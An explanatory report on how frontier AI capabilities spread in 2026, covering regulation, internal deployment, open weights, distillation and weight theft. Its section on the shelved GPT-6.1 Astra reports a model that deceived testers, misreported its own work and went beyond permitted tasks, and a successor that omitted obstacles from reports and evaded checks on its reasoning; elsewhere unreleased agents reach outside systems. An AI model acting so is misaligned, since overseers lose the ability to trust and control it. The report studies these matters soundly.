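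The EU's AI Act is the closest written equivalent to what the US government did in June. A developer must notify the European Commission about a general-purpose model trained with very large amounts of computing, but it doesn't need permission to sell the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate such a model and, if necessary, require its developer to restrict it, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. A developer that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the decision in court.

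The Commission's recall power suits hosted models, because a recall can't bring back weights that people have downloaded. Even if the Commission never uses this power, it may lead developers to launch later in Europe than elsewhere. A company that expects questions about a new model can sell it in the United States first and use what it learns there to answer them.

China's rules distinguish more sharply between public and non-public use. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. The measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A factory can therefore use a new model on its own designs sooner than a company can put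 the model in a public chat app. The American review is about hacking, whereas much of the Chinese assessment concerns what the system might tell people about politics.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on safety plans and incident reports. Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028. A developer that has completed the required paperwork can release a model in all three states whenever it chooses, whether to consumers, businesses or approved users. State officials may learn a good deal about how that developer manages its risks, but these laws would not have given them the power to delay GPT-5.6 Sol.

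## Use inside the laboratory, with only the results released

Internal deployment means that a company uses its own model for real work, such as writing software or running experiments, before or without releasing it. Testing what a model can do doesn't count, though the two overlap when the test consists of problems nobody has solved.

Every frontier model is first used inside its company, so the strongest model in existence is nearly always one that the public can't use yet. This is merely a delay if the company plans to release the model. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten open mathematical problems. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quoted the company's explanation that the solutions came from an internal version of Astra, "our next major model". The first customers got Astra on 3 September. But OpenAI has also had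 an internal research model that it never intended to release, according to Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*.

Outsiders may struggle to tell the two apart, because a company can announce a release and then change its mind. Preparations that only make sense for a product, such as setting prices or building safeguards for the general public, are better evidence of a planned release than an announcement is.

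### What the public got from 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model that it had neither released nor named. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* listed some of the claimed results. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate answers to certain problems, and an answer to a question in operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

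In the month before the release, OpenAI made claims that nobody outside the company could check. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI said in September that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Later that month, it said an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training. Some mathematicians complained that OpenAI had published neither the proofs nor a list of the problems.

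The manuscripts largely answered that complaint, because a reader can check a proof without using the model that wrote it. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, OpenAI published them under an open-source licence, and about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others. OpenAI had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish, but the group hasn't endorsed the findings.

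Checking how the model got its results is much harder. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one AI agent answering one prompt. It didn't publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem, although the advisory group had asked for such details, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat the one-prompt claim as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results. Mathematicians can check whether a theorem is true, but they can't test whether the model would do as well on their own problems or ask it to explain a step they don't follow.

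OpenAI also chose the questions. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* points to a programme that gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to the company's best ChatGPT models. The programme helps mathematicians with their own work, but the model used to produce the 722 manuscripts wasn't in ChatGPT when they came out.

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to a company that releases only results. A complete proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, whereas a proposed drug would need years of trials. A company whose model designed a promising drug would also have a reason to patent the design or keep it secret, and patients would then get the drug on the company's terms.

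OpenAI said in October that it was working to release the model responsibly but gave no date, so the manuscripts are best read as early results from a model awaiting release. They show that a company can give the public valuable results without giving it access to the model, but not that OpenAI plans to stop selling its best models.

### The argument for keeping the best model

Some people expect companies to make that change eventually. Their argument runs like this:

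1. A frontier model can speed up the research that produces its successor.
2. A company can't use the same chips for customers and for that research.
3. Rivals can use or learn from a released model, so secrecy protects the company's lead.
4. The company can pay its bills without selling this model, because it has weaker models to sell or investors willing to wait.
5. A company that wants to stay ahead will therefore keep its strongest model to itself.

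Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, set out much of this argument in a January 2025 online comment about o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering. Willison (2025) quoted the central claim, that a developer builds such a model largely to generate training data for its successor, and less to offer it to customers. When o1 solves a hard problem after many wrong turns, the developer can delete the wrong turns and train the next model on what is left. The new model then needs less searching to solve similar problems, so it can attempt harder ones.

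Branwen was mildly surprised that OpenAI had released o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1, instead of using the chips for more training. A company could use each large model to train a better one, then sell small, cheap models that had learned from the large ones. Outsiders might never see the large models.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) puts similar reasoning into a detailed scenario. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, uses a model called Agent-1 to improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. In January 2027 the company decides not to release the next model, Agent-2. It gives danger as the reason but actually wants to concentrate on its own research. Only some of its staff, a few dozen US officials and a number of Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do.

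Safe Superintelligence made a similar plan for a different reason. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company with two partners in 2024. They said its first product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people. They said they would sell nothing before then, to avoid the commercial pressure that comes with products and competitors.

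Sutskever was less sure of the plan by November 2025, when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him. He still saw merit in avoiding the market, but said the company might change course if the work took a long time, or because there is great value in the best AI being available to the public. He had come to put more weight on gradual release, since people find it hard to imagine a powerful AI they have never seen. He thought even a company that went straight for superintelligence would release it in steps. Sutskever had no product to sell, but his reason for gradual release was much the same as the one OpenAI gave in 2023, when it did have a product to sell.

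### How much of a lead secrecy would buy

Some good evidence supports the premise that AI speeds up AI research. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, "High" for the ability to improve AI systems. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, describes the tests behind that rating. In one, the model has to work out from code and logs why an OpenAI experiment failed. In another, it has to cut the time needed to train a small language model. thezvi called the improvement on the second test a huge jump.

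A high score on these tasks doesn't measure how much faster the whole laboratory works, because an experiment can take weeks however quickly the model wrote its code. *AI 2027* gives figures for the speed-up, which allow a rough estimate of the advantage of secrecy. It attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. If a model makes the work on algorithms 50% faster and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, overall progress is about 25% faster.

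| Speed of work on algorithms | Progress made in six months | Lead gained over a rival with no such model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times normal (Agent-1 in early 2026) | 7.5 months' worth | 1.5 months |
| 2 times normal (Agent-1 a year later) | 9 months' worth | 3 months |
| 3 times normal (Agent-2) | 12 months' worth | 6 months |

A company would give up a lot of sales for a lead of six weeks, and even that estimate assumes that its rivals have nothing comparable. In November, the leading companies had comparable models. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). If OpenAI had kept Astra secret, Google's researchers could still have used Carbon. The last row of the table suggests that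 this may not always be so, since a company gains more from being the only one to have a model the more that model speeds up research.

So far, the developers have not kept research ability to themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released with the High rating, and subscribers to the $20 plan could use it from the first day. OpenAI strengthened its protections against distillation, so it did worry about rivals learning from the model, but it sold it anyway. Anthropic limited some AI research skills in both Fable and Mythos during training. This reduces what rivals' researchers could gain from buying access, but a developer that wanted to use those skills itself would need a separate internal model.

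### Chips and bills

Anthropic's rationing of Fable showed that chips were scarce in 2026. Sutskever argued in the same interview that the large companies have less of an advantage in research than their budgets suggest, because much of their computing goes to serving customers.

It is hard to say how much computing a company would free for research by not selling its strongest model. Anthropic spent about $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but that total combines training with serving customers, and the gain depends on the split. Suppose a company uses half its chips for research and half for customers, and its strongest model takes up a fifth of the customers' half. If it stopped selling that model, it could move 10% of its chips to research, which would then have a fifth more. But many of the customers would switch to its next-best model, which needs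 chips too. If serving those customers took half as many chips as before, research would gain only a tenth.

Producing results of the kind OpenAI released in October takes very little computing away from customers. The average result needed about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. For the ten results in August, thezvi quoted OpenAI's estimate that finding all the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 in total at its GPT-5.6 Sol prices. The Navier–Stokes work involved a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars in computing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. A company can therefore sell a model while using it on a list of hard problems, but it has to choose between customers and its own work when it wants to run thousands of agents at once or train the next model.

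The premise that a laboratory could pay its bills this way is the weakest at the moment. GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with September's GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI had kept GPT-6.2 Astra inside, its best product would have been eight points behind Anthropic's and three behind Google's when its revenue was already flat. OpenAI was also trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg (2026), and investors would be unlikely to pay that for a company that was losing customers. Safe Superintelligence can live on investors' money because, unlike OpenAI, it doesn't have a billion users to serve.

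Sol gives some support to Branwen's idea of selling a small model instead. On one test of changes to existing software, it came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that many of its employees use Sol by default. If most customers are happy with Sol, OpenAI would lose less by keeping Astra internal. But OpenAI released both models on the same day, and Astra had also become cheaper to use. On the Artificial Analysis tests, GPT-6.2 Astra cost $4.00 per task, compared with $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra.

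### What AI 2027 forecast for 2026

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, mostly predicted that AI systems would be released in 2026. Those forecasts can now be compared with events.

| Forecast in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early 2026: rivals match OpenBrain's last public model, and it releases Agent-1, which it has been using internally | Anthropic sold Fable 5 in June, two months after partners got Mythos Preview; OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September after using it internally |
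| Late 2026: OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, which is ten times cheaper than Agent-1 | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol in November, which nearly matched Astra on one coding test at a fifth of the cost |
| OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on computing | Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months |
| January 2027: OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 secret | OpenAI published results from an unreleased model in October 2026 and said it was working to release it |

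The scenario correctly predicted that competition would bring strong models out of the laboratory. In it, OpenBrain releases Agent-1 because other companies have caught up with its previous model. Similarly, competition from GPT-5.6 Sol helped keep Fable 5 in Anthropic's subscription plans. The scenario also correctly predicted cheaper versions, though the real price gap was smaller than predicted.

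The real delays had different causes. In the scenario, OpenBrain reassures the government that Agent-1 will refuse malicious requests and then releases it. In 2026 Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because it didn't trust its safeguards, and the US government took Fable 5 off the market for 19 days. The leading company also had a less secure lead than OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind.

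That last difference matters for the forecast about Agent-2, in which OpenBrain can keep the model secret because nobody else sells anything as good. No company was in that position in November 2026. A secret Agent-2 would also differ from OpenAI's mathematics model, whose work OpenAI put online for anyone to read. At publication, *AI 2027* treated 2027 as the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but the median estimates behind it were somewhat later, so an uneventful January wouldn't refute it. A stronger sign that the forecast was right would be a company that stopped releasing its best models while its rivals were still far behind.

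### GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but said on 28 September that it wouldn't. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests, and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

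The model had improved in other ways, including largely overcoming what OpenAI calls laziness, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI decided to keep the base model and put it through more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the better attempts. The results would go into later GPT-6 models.

GPT-6.1 Astra is one of the models in between that Branwen thought outsiders would never see. But Branwen expected companies to keep such models because they were more valuable for internal use, whereas OpenAI said this one wasn't good enough to sell. OpenAI's explanation is fairly believable, because a company that only wanted the chips for research could have blamed a shortage of capacity, as others had, instead of telling the press on the eve of its developer conference that its new model misled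 people.

OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. Subscribers to the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans could use it that day in ChatGPT Work and Codex. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

The replacement may still have some of the shelved model's fault. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading some checks on its written reasoning. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, the September model, so users can't tell from them how much OpenAI improved on the model it shelved.

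### What outsiders can find out

A model can affect people without being released. In 2026, unreleased OpenAI agents reached outside systems, including Hugging Face's and an Australian health database. These agents included the research model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

OpenAI now treats internal use as a kind of release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledged that a model with strong hacking skills could take harmful actions on its own during development as well as after launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the precautions it took with Astra:

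1. A model has to pass tests of its behaviour before staff can use it.
2. A limited group uses it first, before it becomes more widely available inside the company as a coding agent.
3. Automatic monitoring covers all work in which the model uses tools, and alerts people who can stop it.
4. Encryption and tighter access controls protect the stored versions of the model.

OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet these rules until the work complied. It also modeled its monitoring of Astra's customers on the system it had built for its staff, so internal use can make a later release safer. But OpenAI published this account on the day it released Astra, and a company that never released a model would have no launch at which to publish a similar account.

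Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive the people who run them, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that economic and strategic incentives could quickly increase the number of AI systems that companies use only internally. It also warned that outside researchers would understand these systems least. Apollo's researchers could learn little about what companies were already doing, and the report had to account for this.

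When a company releases a model, customers notice faults, journalists compare it with other models and researchers can test it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use produces no such signals, and that most legal duties begin only when a company releases a system. It adds that a single check may miss the danger when a model can call on other AI systems, change the code they run on and start training runs. An engineer who approves one change to that code may not know how it will affect what the next model learns.

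Under California's SB 53, a large developer's published safety framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. But the public has no right to see the summaries, and the law requires a public report on a model only when the developer releases that model.

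The EU's AI Act is less clear. Most of its duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer puts a model on the European market. Under the act's preamble, these duties shouldn't apply to a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But under the same passage, the most capable models, which the act classes as posing systemic risk, should always be subject to the relevant duties. The European Commission could rely on that sentence to claim authority over a frontier model that never left the laboratory, and the developer could reply that it hadn't put the model on the market.

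OpenAI's 2023 statement went further than either law. It suggested that developers might at some point need an independent review before they start to train a new system, and that major governments should have insight into the largest training runs. Such a review would cover a model even if its developer never meant to sell it. Under the present rules, the public learned of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults because OpenAI chose to disclose them.

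## Open weights, imitation and theft

On the routes described so far, a model stays on computers that its developer or a partner controls, so the developer can still change who uses it and how. A capability can also spread beyond that control if the developer publishes the weights, another company imitates the model through distillation or independently builds one as good, or someone steals the weights.

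A developer decides whether to publish its model's weights, but has no say in whether a competitor independently builds a similar model. Theft means the developer's security has failed. Companies often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but if a rival distils a developer's model through accounts opened under false names, the developer's controls have failed.

| How the capability spreads | Who decides | What others get | What the first developer can still do |
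|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The developer | The model itself | Take the file down, which leaves existing copies in place |
| Independent work | A competitor | A different model of similar ability | Compete |
| Distillation by a rival | The rival | A different model with part of the ability | Close accounts and limit what the answers reveal |
| Theft | The thief | The model itself | Repair the breach, which leaves the stolen copy in place |

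Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open weights come with "no undo button", because deleting the original doesn't delete the copies. The developer's classifiers run on its own servers, so they don't protect the copies. The copies are still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can remove those refusals with a little further training. Well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident when they adapt a model to a new task. Meta's licence banned military use, but people in China allegedly used its models for military purposes.

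Users also benefit from this permanence. Nobody could withdraw a hospital's downloaded model the way the US government withdrew Claude Fable 5.

### Distillation and theft

To distil a rival's model, a company sends it many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had done this to Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could reach, so checking accounts one at a time might reveal little. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month. Both companies compete with the firms they accuse, and outsiders can't check the account records.

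Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can pass on only the abilities those answers show. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested how far Moonshot's Kimi K3 could get towards working exploits for 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It did better than GLM-5.2, the previous best open model, but much worse than the leading American models, and The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the gap. That would make sense if Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on answers from the public versions of American models, which refuse most requests to write exploits. Those answers would have included many good examples of ordinary programming but few of attacks.

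Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its skills, including those the developer blocks for the public. But the weights of a trillion-parameter model fill about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, and sending that over a one-gigabit-per-second line takes a little over two hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to a hundredth of that speed, the transfer takes more than nine days, during which somebody may notice it. The limit doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

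The best-known leaks came from people who had legitimate access to the models. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers, and the weights were on an internet forum within about a week. In 2024 the French AI company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older Mistral model.

Those leaked models reached the public, but a stolen frontier model might not. In the AI 2027 scenario, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, and China uses them for its own research. A government that had gone to such trouble to get a model would have little reason to release it. Theft could therefore give a rival state the strongest existing model while ordinary people in both countries kept using weaker ones.

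### How far open models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, and worked through the period day by day:

1. Take the highest-scoring open model available that day.
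2. Look back for the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than it.
3. Count the days between the two dates.
4. Average the result over all the days from 1 January to 28 May.

"Not significantly better" is a generous test. Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher at least 5% of the time. If the open model's score has to be higher outright, the average gap grows to six months. Kimi K2.6, for instance, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier.

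Epoch also measured an average gap of eight points. That is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so four months is probably at the low end. Epoch gives two more reasons why the real gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones, and developers of closed models don't always release their best models.

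AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, is the main source on hacking skills. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, some suited to a data analyst and others to a security expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier, in February.

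The institute also ran a longer test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks, and because it can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long job.

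Other estimates are similar. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research put the lag on cyber tasks at about 5.7 months. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, thought the lag might be only five to seven months.

It's unclear whether open models are catching up. Their lag in cyber ability shrank from the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025, but their lag in general ability grew slightly from Epoch's average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

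### When an open model should have matched Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to its partners on 7 April 2026. Adding each lag to that date gives a rough forecast of when anyone could download a model as good.

| Measure | Lag | Match expected |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 4 months | 7 August |
| Short cyber tasks | 4 months | 7 August |
| Cyber tasks, Lyptus estimate | 5.7 months | Late September |
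| General ability, stricter test | 6 months | 7 October |
| Long attacks on simulated networks | Nearly 7 months | Early November |

Mythos Preview was a bigger step forward than the forecast assumes. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in writing exploits. AISI warned that its own estimate of open models' lag couldn't be used to predict how soon they would repeat such a jump.

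Z.ai announced the first candidate, GLM-5.3, on 14 August, near the start of the window and a little over four months after Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's test on Chrome's JavaScript engine, the two models built almost the same number of complete exploits.

Broader tests were less favourable to GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that it scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that means closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The security firm Irregular had it attempt 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind the leading models.

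By November the gap looked smaller. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, had models try to break into two simulated corporate networks. A version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol for approved Daybreak users reached about 81% of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model reached 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. In the harder network, which the models had to use to get into a second company, the OpenAI model reached 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model reached 21. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

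So the August-to-November forecast was about right for writing browser exploits. For long attacks, open models had come close to a restricted American model by November, but none of these tests compared them directly with Mythos Preview.

By then the most capable models had improved further. AISI built a hardened network called Zero Energy without deliberately leaving a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) listed the caveats: AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. If open models still lag by four to seven months, one would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027.

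### Does restriction only delay the spread?

Critics of restricted access can build a simple argument on these figures:

1. Whatever one developer can build, others will match within months.
2. At least one of them will publish the weights.
3. Nobody can recall published weights or keep safeguards on them.
4. Restricting a model therefore only delays the spread of its dangerous abilities.

One can accept the conclusion but object to the word "only", because restriction is meant to buy defenders time for repairs. A paper summarised in a post that Mediafax reproduced compared 13 large American firms that had Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese technology firms that couldn't get it. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month. The gain shrank to about 40% when they were compared with 26 large firms outside China. That figure is probably fairer because those firms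 are more like the 13. Anthropic chose the 13, so they may have been improving faster anyway, and disclosed flaws aren't always repaired.

Once an open model catches up, defenders have less time to make each repair. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the code for those fixes but had not yet shipped them in an update, so even people who install every update immediately would have been exposed.

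Another reply is that an open model can match a closed model's score and still be less capable. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly below the strongest closed American models. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as a closed model only 3.4 months older. Claude Fable 5 was already at 60, so an open model can be a few months behind an older closed model and still be well below the newest one.

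Models short of the best can still do harm, or useful work. The firm A Security built several new web applications, so that no model could have trained on them, and planted 14 flaws in each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, more than any of the five closed models in the test, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. It cost $0.81 for each confirmed flaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol cost $31.85. The test didn't include the strongest closed models, and DeepSeek strayed from its assigned target more often than the other models. For ordinary office work, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow.

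The gap might also widen if open developers that depend on distillation can't use the best models, because they would have only weaker ones to copy from. Kimi K3's poor results on exploits fit this idea. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is evidence against it, because it nearly matched Mythos Preview on Chrome exploits even though Chinese firms couldn't get access to that model. Z.ai either developed the skill by itself or learned enough from models that were on sale, so withholding Mythos Preview didn't slow it by much, though withholding a model may slow other developers.

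### Why companies publish, and when they stop

The argument also depends on companies continuing to publish their weights, which is less certain than their ability to catch up. A Chinese company benefits from publishing in several ways. American rules limit its supply of advanced chips, so it helps when foreign companies run the model on their own chips. A European bank that wouldn't send its records to China can use the model on its own server. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that publishing earned respect and helped attract talented staff.

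Mistral sells to European companies and public bodies that want to control their own systems, so its products include models they can download. Meta released its models openly mainly because its business didn't depend on selling access to them. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that open release therefore wouldn't undercut its income, and that Meta didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed system.

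These reasons weaken as a model becomes more valuable, because a company that earns more from services that use it has more to lose by giving it away. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but Epoch AI lists the company's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an API. It lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus the same way, although Alibaba has published many other Qwen models. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reported that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 first to trusted partners. At the same time, Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to look for flaws in customers' code.

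Governments have so far done more to encourage publication than to prevent it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration supported open models and argued that they could become global standards, which would favour whichever country had made them. China promoted open-source AI in a national plan the following month. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, as Özcan and colleagues point out. The White House's review of new models reportedly excludes open ones for now.

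Specialists mostly disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from an open model. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both may be right about different victims, because Hugging Face has engineers who can set up such a defence during an attack and a small hospital doesn't.

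### Downloadable, but not at home

Frontier-sized models are too large to run on a home computer, even when their weights are open. Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone take up 1.05 terabytes of memory, about 33 times the 32 gigabytes a good home computer might have. Storing each parameter in half a byte cuts this to 525 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality, but that is still about 16 times what the computer has.

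A company would use server chips instead. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them hold the one-byte version with about 78 gigabytes left for the text the model is working on. A server like that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. One Qwen model, for example, has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion at a time. This makes the model faster, but the computer must keep all the weights ready because the model may use different ones for the next token.

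Smaller models can run on home computers. Google's Gemma 4 31B has 31 billion parameters, which take up about 15.5 gigabytes at half a byte each and fit on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for such a card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. If that still holds, a person with a good gaming computer could run a model with roughly Mythos Preview's general ability by April 2027. But the finding predates Mythos Preview, and a small model may match a large one on tests without being able to complete the same long tasks.

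Most people who want a large open model will therefore use it through a hosting company, which can be very cheap. AISI estimated that an attack simulation of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At DeepSeek's average rate per token, the document task from the section on subscriptions would cost a little over one cent, or somewhat more if less of the text were repeated.

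The user then depends on the host, much as a ChatGPT user depends on OpenAI. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes an attack on Prime Intellect, which sells access to open models. In November an intruder replaced the company's copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with one that refused almost nothing. The substitute did as well as the original on two tests of ability, so the quality of its answers gave customers no reason to suspect a change. Unlike ChatGPT users, they could move to another host and keep using the same model.

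Avoiding this dependence takes money and skills. Stinckwich and colleagues studied what an AI system would need to be certified as a digital public good, a category of open technology that serves development. No AI system had yet received that status.

### Opening a model in stages

Özcan and colleagues propose that companies should open a model only as far as they have shown it to be safe. A scheme of that kind could work in four steps:

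1. The developer tests the model with its refusals removed, because some users will remove them.
2. It offers the model on its own servers and watches for misuse.
3. It lets approved organisations download the weights under contract.
4. It publishes the weights once defenders have had time to prepare, or once other open models are just as capable.

Vetting downloaders would exclude few home users, since hardly any household could run a trillion-parameter model. Universities and hosting companies could apply for approval. But each approved organisation would hold a complete copy, and the Llama and Mistral leaks show that one person can release it. The developer can hide a different mark in each copy, as Mistral had done, and trace a leak to its source, but by then the file is public. Researchers who only need to examine the weights could work on the developer's machines instead, but a hospital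 that wants to keep its records on site could not.

AISI suggests combining several measures, including changes to training. A developer could leave material about making weapons out of the training data, so that the model would be less able to help make them even if users removed its refusals. Leaving out material about hacking is harder, because much of what a model must learn to repair software also helps it break software.

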